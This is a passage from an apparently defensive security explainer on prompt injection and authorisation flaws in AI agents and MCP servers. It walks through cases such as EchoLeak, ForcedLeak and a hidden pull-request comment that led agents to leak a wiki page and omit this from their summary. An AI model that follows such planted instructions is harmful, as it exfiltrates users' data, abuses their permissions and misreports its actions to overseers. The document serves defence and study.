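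In Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the maintainers reason that the SDK does not protect a client and its local server from each other, and that a malicious server can already execute code because someone has run it. Anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves, since the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

This accurately describes what happens after the server starts, but OX mainly objects to the step before, when an application lets a stranger choose the program. The SDK probably couldn't prevent that by inspecting the program, because it can't determine whether a program supports MCP without running it. The security company Penligent similarly argues that a local client has to start something to communicate with a local server. Ordinary programming languages also have functions that start any program they are given, and nobody counts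 every such function as a vulnerability.

OX's argument about defaults is stronger. The Hacker News (2026) lists five flaws that share the same core problem and that others had reported independently over the previous year, including one in Anthropic's MCP Inspector. When so many developers make the same mistake, a clearer interface would probably help. OX proposed that the SDK run only commands declared in advance, block high-risk programs by default, or require developers to set a flag before using a command that contains outside input. OX also wanted marketplaces to verify servers, after 9 of 11 accepted its harmless test server.

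These proposals differ in strength. A block on high-risk programs would probably have missed the attack on Flowise, which used a package runner that many legitimate MCP servers need. A filter inside the SDK would have the same difficulty, although critics cite Flowise as proof that developers can't filter commands safely. Declaring commands in advance is much safer, because the outsider only chooses an entry and can't supply a program or its arguments. Developers can do this without waiting for the SDK. A flag would make dangerous uses easy for a reviewer to find, but it would not stop an attack by itself.

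The transport is reasonable for a developer who configures a server on their own laptop. It becomes a vulnerability when a product lets website visitors, other customers or a model edit the launch command, and the product's developers are the ones who can fix it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's installation withstood OX's testing, so the transport can be used securely.

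Anthropic updated its security guidance after OX's report, advising caution with stdio adapters. In April, The Hacker News listed CVE numbers for 11 products and marked three of them as patched: LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT. Companies that use any of the others need to check for a fix or keep untrusted users from accessing the configuration.

### Sandboxes and their limits

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system restricts what a program can read, change and connect to. Sandboxing is especially useful for command tools, because no input check can always distinguish a harmful command from a useful one. It also limits the damage from an undetected flaw in a handler or template.

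For a coding agent, the sandbox can be a fresh container or virtual machine for each task. It holds a copy of the project and the software needed to build it, but no cloud role, password file or login key. It blocks outgoing connections by default, except to a few necessary destinations such as a package repository. The host application, its approval settings and its list of MCP servers stay outside the sandbox, so code inside can't change them.

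If a task needs a credential, a separate service outside the sandbox can use it on the agent's behalf. For example, the agent can ask the service to upload a finished change to one repository. The attacker's code might still misuse the service during the task, but it couldn't copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

Small exceptions can undo this isolation. Developers sometimes mount their whole home directory in a container for convenience, which exposes the keys stored there. Others give the container access to the service that creates containers, and a program with that access can usually start a new container with the host's entire disk attached. Containers also share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape from, but needs more resources to run.

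Even a sandbox that code can't escape doesn't protect the project files inside it. The agent can change those files, so the attacker's code can too. It might add a back door to the source code. When a developer merges the change and runs the program on a laptop, the back door runs outside the sandbox with the developer's credentials. Someone has to review the change, and the company's build system should run it in another sandbox before anyone runs it elsewhere.

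Data can also leave through permitted channels. An approved MCP server in a container can still send the contents of every tool call to an attacker if it has outbound network access, as mcpblog.dev points out. Allowing only a short list of destinations makes this harder, but an attacker may have an account on one of them, such as a public code repository that accepts uploads from strangers.

Finally, a sandbox restricts only the process inside it, and an agent often has tools that run elsewhere. Even if the shop ran its assistant's Python interpreter in a perfect sandbox, planted text could still lead the model to call the refund tool or look up another customer's order. The host application passes those calls to the shop's own systems, where the service account may have permission to carry them out.

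## When the agent opens records its user may not see

The refund tool and the order lookup run on systems that hold every customer's data. In an ordinary web shop, the customer's browser sends proof of the login with each request, so the order system can check that the customer owns the order. An agent puts a model and one or more tool servers between the browser and the order system, and the proof is often not passed on beyond the chat window. Broken object-level authorisation (BOLA) in agents often starts this way.

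### One order and three designs

Suppose the shop opens its assistant to customers. Ana has logged in and owns order 4417, while order 4418 belongs to Ben. Ana asks where order 4418 is, and the model writes a call to `get_order` with that number. Whether the tool returns Ben's order depends largely on which credential it uses.

In the first design, the tool uses one powerful service account for everybody. The database confirms that this account may read the orders table and returns Ben's order. Nothing checks whether Ana owns order 4418, so this is BOLA. Text that a stranger planted in a product review could make the assistant fetch the same order without Ana asking, or change orders if the account and tools allow it. The shop could keep the service account and have the tool's handler refuse any order that isn't Ana's, but the handler would then be the only barrier, and a mistake in one handler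 could expose every order.

In the second design, the tool forwards Ana's access token, the credential her software received when she logged in. The order service reads her identity from the token, finds that order 4418 belongs to Ben, and refuses the request, even if planted text prompted it. But the token only identifies the requester. A service that accepts any valid token without checking that the requester owns the order still has BOLA. Ana's token may also give access to her saved addresses and payment details, so planted text can lead the assistant to misuse those if it has tools for them.

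In the third design, the tool server exchanges Ana's token for a narrower one. It sends her token to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and receives a new one for this job. The internet standard for the exchange, RFC 8693, lets the new token name both Ana and the software acting for her. Its contents might amount to this:

```
subject:   Ana
actor:     support assistant
audience:  order service
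scope:     read orders
expires:   in 5 minutes
```

The audience is the service that the token is for, and other services should reject the token. The order service should also reject it for anything except reading. It still has to check that Ana owns the order, as in the second design.

| Design | Whom the order service can check | Check against order 4418 | What planted text can achieve in Ana's session |
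|---|---|---|---|
| One service account | The assistant | None, unless the handler adds one | Read any order, and change any order if the account and tools allow it |
| Forwarded user token | Ana | Ana against the owner, if the service does its job | Anything Ana may do that the assistant has a tool for |
| Exchanged token | Ana, with the assistant named as actor | The same | Read Ana's own orders through this tool |

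### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

A developer who builds the second design with MCP may end up with token passthrough, where the MCP server forwards the client's token without checking it. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* lists the risks as bypassed security controls, unreliable audit trails and broken trust boundaries.

For example, the shop might also connect its assistant to an outside company's MCP server for parcel insurance. If that server and the order service accept the same token, anyone who breaks into the insurer's server can take Ana's token and read her orders. The Model Context Protocol's guidance describes this risk in general terms. The shop would also struggle to investigate, because a log entry with Ana's token doesn't show whether her software or someone else's server sent the request. The guidance adds that a server that only forwards requests today may need its own controls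 later, and that these are easier to add if it already has separate tokens.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* requires a server to reject any incoming token unless it can verify that the token was issued for it. If the server then calls another service, it uses a separate token for that service. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also requires clients to name the target server when they request a token, so that the authorisation server can bind the token to that target. Not every authorisation server supports this.

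Developers have found the rule hard to follow. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) complains that the June 2025 specification ruled out passthrough but had no standard way for an MCP server to authenticate to the service behind it, and that even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. Bishop Fox names two acceptable alternatives, token exchange and a service account, and the service account is the easier one. It satisfies the rule on tokens but brings back the first design, so a developer who fixes passthrough this way can introduce BOLA unless the handler checks ownership.

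An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization has since closed part of the gap. It has been stable since 18 June 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026). An employee logs in once through the company's identity provider, which issues a grant for one MCP server, and the client exchanges the grant for an access token. MLOps Community's *MCP 2026–07–28* explains that employees previously had to authorise each server themselves, with no central audit log. The extension carries the employee's identity only as far as the MCP server. The server still needs a separate token for the order service behind it, and someone still has to write the ownership check.

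Model Context Protocol (2025) advises local servers that use the stdio transport to take credentials from their environment, such as a key stored in the user's settings. This is reasonable on one person's laptop, but if a company moves the same server to a shared machine without changing how it gets credentials, every caller gets the same identity.

### A missing check or a misused permission

Suppose a shop's order service lets customers open only their own orders but lets clerks open any order. Ana, a customer, wants the address of another customer, Ben, so she writes instructions to the agent in the delivery note on her own order, 4417. When a clerk asks the agent why order 4417 is late, the agent reads the note, fetches Ben's order, 4418, with the clerk's token and puts his address in a message to Ana.

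The order service correctly confirmed that the clerk may read order 4418, and the messaging service correctly confirmed that the clerk may write to Ana. No check was missing, so this is a confused deputy problem rather than BOLA. The agent used the clerk's authority to act for Ana.

The two faults are easy to mix up because BOLA also fits Hardy's broad description of a confused deputy, as the electricity company's site did. PolicyLayer's *Confused Deputy*, for example, uses the term for MCP servers that lose the user's identity and let one user's agent read another user's data. This is the fault in the first design, and an ownership check fixes it but does not protect the clerk. A model that ignored all planted text would protect the clerk, but in the first design it would still give Ben's order to Ana when she asked for it.

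To tell the two apart, a tester can remove the planted text and have the same user request the record directly. If the user receives the record without having a right to it, the service has BOLA. If the user is entitled to the record, the fault lies in how the agent came to request it and where it sent the result.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* describes a Microsoft example of the second kind. A finance agent uses an outside MCP server to add details to invoices. The server's operator changes a tool description so that the agent retrieves unpaid invoices and attaches them to its next call. If the employee using the agent is allowed to see those invoices, an ownership check passes, and the task appears to finish normally.

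### Chatbots without an ownership check

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real case of broken object-level authorization (BOLA) that the researcher Sumit Shah published in November 2025. An online shop's public chatbot took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a function that searched the order database. No part of the system checked whether the visitor had logged in or owned the order. Order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, and nothing limited how many a visitor could try. The chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses, sometimes for several orders at once.

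The paper presents the case as prompt injection combined with BOLA. But its sample prompt only asks, in slightly odd wording, for the contact details on an order, and doesn't try to override any instruction. An ownership check in the lookup function would have blocked the request however it was worded. Because the shop's visitors were anonymous, it first needed a way to identify them. It could have required a login, or asked for the email address on the order and checked it in code before releasing anything.

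Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes a public chatbot that resisted every attempt to get it outside its set boundaries. It then offered to retrieve the first 100 entries in a table, and when the tester accepted, it returned 100 rows of highly sensitive customer data. The client took the chatbot down the same day. The model had worked as designed, but it had access that no public chatbot should have had.

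Sprocket Security found a similar split between model and service in a healthcare company's scheduling assistant. The assistant deflected every prompt injection the testers tried, but any logged-in user could call the interface function that the company's own software used to send the assistant's replies to the user's screen. The function accepted any session identifier, including one the testers had made up. An attacker who knew a patient's session identifier could have shown that patient a false message that appeared to come from the assistant. The identifiers were random and the testers found no function that listed them, so an attacker would have needed a leaked one, for example from a log.

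The injected messages didn't enter the conversation history that the model reads, so the testers couldn't use the flaw to plant text there. A test of the model alone would have missed the flaw. Praetorian's *As Strong as Your Weakest Parameter* likewise traces a critical flaw in an internal chat assistant to one misconfigured parameter rather than to prompt injection.

### What researchers find in ordinary services

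*Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) examines which forms of BOLA appear in public reports on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite researchers to report flaws. Kaur took the 200 most upvoted reports from January 2021 to January 2026 with the tag "IDOR" or "Improper Access Control". Of these, 122 passed a first filter and 107 were fully classified by Claude Sonnet 4.6 under fixed criteria, with human review of doubtful cases. Kaur confirmed 84 as BOLA and sorted them into six families.

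The reports are about web services in general, so the last column below is an extrapolation to agents.

| Family | Cases | What the attacker does | Possible form in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level | 35 | Changes, deletes or triggers something on another user's object | The cancellation tool accepts Ben's order |
| Direct reference | 31 | Reads another user's object by giving a known or guessable identifier | The lookup tool returns Ben's order |
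| Tenant isolation | 7 | Crosses from one organisation's data to another's | A shared agent searches another company's files |
| Workflow context | 5 | Uses access that should have ended when the object's state changed | The agent opens a customer's file after the clerk has lost access to it |
| Chained disclosure | 4 | Gets an identifier from one function and uses it in another | A search tool reveals an order number that the lookup tool accepts |
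| Object rebinding | 2 | Changes the field that names the owner | The tool trusts a user ID written by the model |

The first two families account for nearly four-fifths of the cases, but it is uncertain which is larger. When Kaur gave each of the 29 companies and agencies equal weight, direct reference led 37.5% to 32.4%. Kaur also classified 20 reports by hand without seeing the model's answers and agreed with the model on 17. All three disagreements were over which of those two families a report belonged to.

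Across all families, the attacker read data in 44 cases and changed, deleted or triggered something in 39. A test that only tries to read another user's record would miss many of those 39. Planted text is well suited to exploiting them because the attacker doesn't need to see a reply.

Kaur also warns against relying on identifiers that are hard to guess. Of the 51 reports with a known identifier format, 31 involved sequential numbers. The other 20 include encoded identifiers, some of which contain a sequential number that an attacker can decode, increase by one and encode again. Truly random identifiers appeared in only about 2% of all cases, so they may well help. They probably help less with an agent, because its search tool may supply the identifier.

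These figures aren't rates for enterprise agents. The sample leaves out companies that don't publish reports, favours reports that other researchers liked, and includes only one case from finance.

### Agents connected to a database

Some companies give their agents a database connection instead of a lookup function. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, Park calls the resulting attack "return-to-tool", in which the agent reads planted text and then uses its approved tools against the party it serves. In one scenario, an agent that sorts support tickets reads authentication tokens from the production database and posts them in a public comment thread. In another, planted text in a ticket makes the agent encrypt every customer's email address, using the database's own encryption function and a key only the attacker has.

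Park argues that role-based access control doesn't help because it controls which tables an agent may use, but not which rows. It can still keep a ticket-sorting agent out of the table of authentication tokens. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, which Park's scenarios use, can also restrict rows in the tables the agent does need. Such a rule needs an identity to compare with the row's owner, and a shared service account doesn't identify the customer. The application can pass the customer's identity to the database as a setting, but an agent that may write any query could change it. It is safer to log in with a database account that has only that customer's access, or to give the model a few fixed queries and fill in the customer's identity in code.

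A read-only connection was not a reliable limit either. Trend Micro found that a packaged PostgreSQL server for MCP still had a flaw that allowed its read-only mode to be bypassed, more than a year after the flaw became public. The package had been downloaded over 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made containers. Docker Hub removed it shortly after Trend Micro reported the problem in January 2026. Park infers from the downloads that many companies were exposed, but names no company that lost data this way.

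Trend Micro also hid text in a passport image to make a document-reading agent leak other customers' records. In a test of 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, the attack fully or partly succeeded against models from nearly every vendor. "Partial" success could cover different outcomes, so the test is weak evidence of how often the attack works.

An agent that starts automatically when a ticket or passport arrives has no logged-in user, which makes the fault harder to classify. If the agent acts for the customer who sent the document, returning anyone else's record is broken object-level authorization (BOLA). If it acts for an employee who may read the whole table, every check can pass and the agent is a confused deputy. Many companies probably never decide whom the agent acts for, so it can read whatever its service account can. For sorting tickets, it is safer to have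 the agent act for the customer, since it rarely needs anyone else's records.

### The Azure DevOps case

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing, reviewing and releasing code. Microsoft's MCP server for it uses the credentials of whoever runs the agent, whereas the first design uses a shared identity. On 21 July 2026, Manifold Security showed that planted text could still make an agent misuse those credentials.

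*Invisible Ink* (2026) describes the demonstration by Manifold researcher Francisco Rosales. The attacker has access to one project and opens a pull request, a proposed change for a colleague to review. Its description contains a hidden comment that the web page doesn't display but the MCP server returns in full. The reviewer, who has access to more projects, asks an agent to review the change. The agent follows instructions in the hidden comment. It starts a release process in a payments project, opens a confidential wiki page and posts the page's contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request. The hidden comment also includes an instruction to leave these actions out of the agent's summary. Manifold confirmed the attack with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

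An ownership check in Azure DevOps would not have stopped the attack, because the reviewer was allowed to do everything the agent did. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, also stresses that the agent worked with the developer's permissions. The attacker had no rights in the payments project and used the reviewer's rights through the agent.

Microsoft had already added markers around untrusted text in the results of some tools, including those for wiki pages, but not around pull request descriptions. Extending the markers to those descriptions would make the attack less likely to work. A more dependable safeguard is to give the agent a token for only the project under review and to leave out tools for releases and wiki pages. The agent then could not have reached the payments project even if the model had followed the planted text. As of 22 July,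 Microsoft had acknowledged the report but had not released a fix or assigned a CVE number.

### Checks inside every tool handler

For BOLA, the repair belongs in the code that carries out the tool call. A cancellation tool could work like this:

```
cancel_order(arguments, session):
    user = session.user
    refuse if user is empty
    order = find_order(arguments.order_id)
    refuse if order is missing
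        or not allowed(user, "cancel", order)
    cancel(order)
```

The model writes `arguments`, and the application fills in `session` from the login. On a remote MCP server, the server takes the identity from the request's access token after validating the token. The tool's specification has no field for a user ID because the model would fill it in, and an attacker could use planted text to set the value. Sprocket Security found the same mistake in the healthcare assistant, where a second function trusted the user ID in the request and so let a caller open a chat session in another user's name.

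The `allowed` function checks the person, the action and the record together. Ana can read order 4417 but might not be allowed to cancel it once it has left the warehouse, and a clerk who can read every order might not be allowed to refund them. The handler runs this check on every call, because access can end while the agent is still working. It gives the same refusal for a missing order as for a forbidden one, so nobody can use the tool to find out which order numbers exist.

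A tool that returns many records needs to check the user's permission for each one. A search tool should remove forbidden results before they reach the model, because the model may not reliably follow an instruction to keep them secret. A document index that the company built with an administrator's account needs the same filtering, since it may contain passages from files that most employees can't open. Developers can look for gaps by making the same call with two different accounts, as the testing tool AuthProbe does.

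None of these checks stops the attack on the clerk. The company can limit it by narrowing the agent's authority to the task, an approach similar to Hardy's capabilities. When the clerk opens order 4417 and asks a question about it, the application can issue a token for that order alone, before the model reads the delivery note. A call for order 4418 then fails, even though the clerk could open that order by hand.

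Narrow tokens suit tasks where the application knows in advance which records the agent needs. If the clerk asks which orders are late and why, the agent has to read hundreds of orders, and an attacker who plants text in one delivery note can use the agent to reach the others. The shop then has to rely on limiting what the agent can change and where it can send what it has read.

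## How flaws are chained and how data leaves

Ana gains nothing by getting the clerk's agent to open Ben's order unless his address also reaches her. Stealing data through an agent takes several steps, and each must make the next possible. Such an attack can be described as a chain of links, each with a precondition and a result.

| Link | What has to be true beforehand | What the attacker gains |
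|---|---|---|
| Entry | The agent reads something the attacker can write | Planted text in the model's context |
| Tool call | The model follows the planted text and has a suitable tool | A tool running with arguments the attacker chose |
| Access | The tool can reach data that the attacker can't | Private data in the model's context |
| Exit | Something the agent writes or requests reaches a place the attacker can see | A copy of the data |

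In the attack on the clerk, the delivery note is the entry and the lookup of order 4418 is the tool call. The clerk's token gives access, and the message to Ana is the exit.

### Why minor flaws add up

A severity score usually describes one flaw on its own. Suppose a reviewer at the shop lists three observations. Customers can write anything in a delivery note, which is what the field is for. The lookup tool returns any customer's order, but only clerks use it. The assistant's chat window displays images from any website, which seems cosmetic. The reviewer could reasonably rate each one low risk, but together they may let any customer steal other customers' addresses. Different teams probably look after the three parts, so it may be nobody's job to notice the combination.

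Most links in such a chain work the same way every time. The model's obedience is the main matter of chance, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, 100 planted notes give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. Real attempts are not fully independent, and someone may notice so many odd delivery notes. But the arithmetic supports the software developer Simon Willison's remark that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, which appears in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a collection from his blog.

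### Four ways out

The simplest way for data to leave is in the agent's answer, if the attacker is the one asking. The online shop's chatbot gave out other customers' addresses this way. When the attacker has planted text instead, the answer goes to the user, and the attacker has to hope that the user passes it on, perhaps by sending a reply the agent has drafted.

A link or image in the answer can carry the data out instead. Many chat windows display the model's Markdown as formatted text, so planted text can instruct the model to write a link or image whose address points to the attacker's server and has private data added to the end. A link works only if the user clicks it, but the browser normally requests an image as soon as the answer appears, and the data arrives in the attacker's server log. Egress rules on the agent's machine don't affect this request because it comes from the user's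 browser. A website can limit such requests with a content security policy (CSP), which tells the browser which domains it may load images and other material from.

The agent may also write data to a record that the attacker can read, as when an agent in Azure DevOps posted a confidential wiki page on the attacker's pull request. Researchers at the security company Cato demonstrated a similar attack on Atlassian's MCP server, which Willison discusses. An outsider submits a support ticket, an employee's agent reads it, and the agent posts internal data as a reply to the same ticket. A filter for suspicious websites would miss this because the data never goes to one.

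Finally, a tool can send the data in an outgoing request, sometimes to a domain on the permitted list. Willison describes an example that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025 against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page disguised as an integration guide contained instructions in tiny type. Antigravity's file tools blocked access to the file that held the user's cloud keys, so the model read it through the command line. The browser tool could open only listed domains, but the default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and view every request sent to it.

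### EchoLeak: four barriers and one email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

The entry was an ordinary email from outside the company. Copilot's retrieval did most of the work of the next two links, because it could bring the email and the company's private material into the same context. The planted text then told the model to put some of that material into a web address. Microsoft had several barriers against this, and Willison explains how Aim Labs got past each one:

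| Barrier | Gap |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that detect prompt injections | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| A filter on links to outside sites | It missed a less common Markdown form that gives the address separately |
| A filter on outside images | It had the same gap |
| A CSP that limited where images could come from | It allowed all Microsoft Teams addresses, and one of these would pass a request on to any other site |

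A reviewer who found the Teams address alone might have rated it a minor flaw. The whole chain has a severity score of 9.3, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, which also reports no evidence of malicious use. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was real-world in that it worked against a product in use, but there is no known victim. It was "zero-click" in that the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, but Copilot still had to retrieve the email while answering a question.

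### ForcedLeak: a permitted domain that anyone could buy

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce product adds AI agents to that software. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns entries in a public web form into records of potential customers, or leads. According to the data-security company Varonis, the form's description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, which leaves ample room for planted text.

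Researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about the new lead, the agent read the description and followed the instructions, using the access granted by the employee's session. Willison reports that the planted text mixed trivial questions with a request for the leads' email addresses, followed by an instruction to include an image whose address contained the result.

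Salesforce's Content Security Policy (CSP) should have blocked the image. But its list of permitted domains included one that had expired, which the researchers registered for $5, according to BeyondMachines. The browser treated it as a Salesforce domain, and the lead data appeared in the researchers' server logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the chain a severity score of 9.4.

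Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce introduced a new restriction on 8 September, and the case became public on 25 September, according to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* by ThaiCERT, the Thai government's cybersecurity team. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Noma's view that the model could not distinguish legitimate data from malicious instructions. The fixes described in the article limit where data can go and don't depend on the model recognising an injection. Salesforce took back the expired domain and now stops its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. Giving the agent narrower access would have helped too, since a question about one lead doesn't require everyone's email address.

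EchoLeak got past a list of permitted domains by using a listed domain that relayed requests, ForcedLeak by using one that had expired, and the Antigravity attack by using one designed to collect requests. A company that relies on such a list therefore has to check who controls each domain and what an outsider can do there, and repeat the check as domains and services change.

### mcp-atlassian: a chain without planted text

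The open-source server mcp-atlassian connects agents to Atlassian's Jira, which stores tickets, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. According to Bishop Fox, it has been downloaded over 4 million times. In February 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a chain of flaws that gave an attacker on the local network remote code execution on the server's machine. The attacker called the server directly, so the first step needed neither planted text nor a model.

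1. The attacker connects to the server. In its network mode, the server by default accepted connections on every network interface and required no login.
2. The attacker sends a request with a header that gives the address of a Confluence site. The server didn't check this address, so the attacker can name their own machine. This is the SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-27826.
3. The attacker calls the tool that downloads Confluence attachments and chooses where to save the file. The tool didn't restrict the location, so it can write the attacker's file over a start-up script. This is the file-path flaw, CVE-2026-27825.
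4. The script runs the next time someone opens a command line on that machine.

Both flaws scored above moderate severity. OSV's *CVE-2026-27826* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the SSRF a score of 8.2. OSV's *CVE-2026-27825* (2026) gives the file-path flaw 9.0, while Bishop Fox gives it 9.1. The SSRF can also remove a precondition for exploiting the file-path flaw. OSV's score for the file-path flaw assumes that the attacker already has some low-level privileges, while its score for the SSRF assumes none. To exploit the file-path flaw alone, an attacker would probably have to get a malicious attachment into the company's real Confluence site, but the SSRF lets them supply the attachment from their own machine.

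Bishop Fox also reports that the SSRF exposed keys and configuration files. Redirecting a request doesn't by itself read a file from disk, so exposing them probably required another tool. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Atlassian package* describes a later flaw that would allow this, in which the attachment-upload tools could open any file on the server and send it out.

Planted text could not easily have started the same chain, because the model writes a tool's arguments but not the request's headers. Planted text could plausibly have exploited the file-path flaw alone, since the save location is an argument, but the attacker would again need an attachment in the real Confluence.

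The project's maintainer released fixes for both flaws on 24 February, three days before Pluto Security published the details, according to the security company Arctic Wolf. GitLab reports that the SSRF fix could be bypassed by DNS rebinding because the server checked the host name only once. Companies still running 0.17.0, the first fixed version, may therefore be exposed.

### What is known about the AI tool in the Binance theft

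On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's first public account, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, suggested that they had used an engineer's compromised laptop to get into a service container, from which they submitted unauthorised withdrawals. A longer Binance report on 3 November also mentioned an internal AI tool.

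*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September, a fake recruiter approached another engineer and eventually got him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs wallet transactions.

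In the article's account of the sequence, the attackers used the AI tool to move from one employee's computer to two others. The article's opening line gives the tool a larger role, saying that the attackers used it to take control of the wallets.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, makes a similar point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that the only new step was using one of the victim's own AI tools. The other steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model". That fits the published sequence. Segal also calls this the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

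The public accounts don't identify the tool or describe what it could do, whose permissions it used, or what instructions it received. They give no evidence of indirect prompt injection. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, so they may have typed requests into the tool through his session. They could also have exploited an ordinary software flaw in the tool. Each possibility needs a different fix. A filter for planted text, for example, wouldn't stop someone using a stolen session.

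Binance's account is also preliminary. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the account is subject to independent review and doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own. On 28 November, a co-chief executive said that Binance had loosened some employee permissions during this year's push to adopt AI and would now tighten them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that excessive access contributed, but no public information connects those permissions to the hijacked tool.

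### Which link to cut

Willison's rule is that one agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". If any of the three is absent, planted text can't make the agent leak private data to an outsider, even if the model follows every instruction in it.

Untrusted content is usually hard to remove. Willison discusses an attack by Zenity Labs on the coding tool Cursor. A customer's email automatically became a Jira ticket, which a developer then asked the agent to handle. The planted text called the target secret an "apple" so that the model would be less likely to recognise a theft. Cursor replied that users should only use MCP servers with trusted content. But a support team can't choose who writes to it, and employees may not know that a ticket began as an outsider's email.

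Removing access to private data is a practical defense for some agents. A coding agent can often use test accounts with strict spending limits, so stolen keys are of little use to an attacker, but an agent that answers questions about customers' orders has to read those orders.

Willison thinks the route by which data leaves is generally the easiest part to remove, and the cases support him. A chat window can display web addresses as plain text and refuse to load outside images, though this makes it somewhat less convenient to use. A company can also require an employee's approval before an agent posts anything outsiders can read. Such posts are usually rare enough that the employee can read each one carefully.

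The page fetcher can be restricted more tightly than by a list of allowed domains. In September 2025, Anthropic released a web-fetching tool for Claude that opens only addresses already in the conversation, such as those from the user or an earlier search, so the model can't add a secret to an address and then open it. Willison points out that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, so the tool may still open an attacker's address. That address can't carry new data, although an attacker who planted several could learn something from which one the agent opened.

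Restricting recipients would not protect the shop's clerk, because Ana, as the customer on the order, is a legitimate recipient. Limiting the token to order 4417 is probably the easier way to break the chain.

Dividing the work among several agents doesn't satisfy the rule if they pass text to one another. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a central agent delegated work to a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table and a private one that only privileged users could reach through the system. The researchers planted text in the public table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question, the database agent read the text, fetched employees' social security numbers and got the central agent to have them emailed to the attacker.

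The access control worked as designed, since the user was entitled to the private table. The researchers ran 3,000 trials on each of five models and counted a success only if the right data reached the attacker's address. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one of the attacks. Vulnerability to a single attack is a low threshold, and the models date from 2025, so we can infer little about how often the attack would work now. The result does show that a company has to apply the rule to the whole system, because the email agent had no access to the database but could send out data retrieved by an agent that did.

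Chains that don't start with planted text are easiest to break at a different point. The mcp-atlassian attack would have failed at the start if the server had required a login or accepted only local connections. Segal recommends running unvetted code in a disposable virtual machine and says this "removes the entire attack". It would probably have contained the fake coding test, but the theft began with a developer tool that an engineer downloaded for his own use, and people tend to install such tools on the machine they work on.

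The three-part rule also covers only data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still damage any records it has permission to change, as in Trend Micro's scenario of the encrypted email addresses. Some companies need agents with all three capabilities. Their alternatives include designs that track where data came from and block the agent from sending data out only after it has read an outsider's text.

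## Defences in the model and in the agent's design

Defences for an agent that must read untrusted text differ mainly in whether the agent's own model or ordinary software makes the final decision. Planted text that deceives the model also defeats a defence that relies on the model's decision, but ordinary software can still stop the attack even when the model has followed every planted instruction.

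| Defence | What decides whether the action happens | How an attack can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt or training | The agent's model | The planted text persuades the model |
| Detector | A second model that screens text | The text looks harmless to the detector |
| Fixed plan with policy checks | The software that runs the plan | False data enters a permitted step, or a policy has a gap |
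| Enforcement in the operating system | The system's kernel, sometimes with advice from a model | The harmful action resembles ordinary work |
| Human approval | A person | The person approves from habit, or can't tell what the action will do |

### Prompts, training and detectors

A warning prompt is the easiest defence to add, taking a developer only minutes. TicketOracle's hardened prompt was an example. A variant called spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so that the model can identify its source. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. *CapLite* (2026) reports that with a repeated prompt, attacks on eight models still succeeded in 969 of 7,432 cases, or 13%. The paper concerns small models, so larger ones may do better.

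Model developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, as Rall and colleagues believe OpenAI did. This training adds no work for companies that use the model, but they usually can't do it themselves because the makers of most commercial models don't release the weights.

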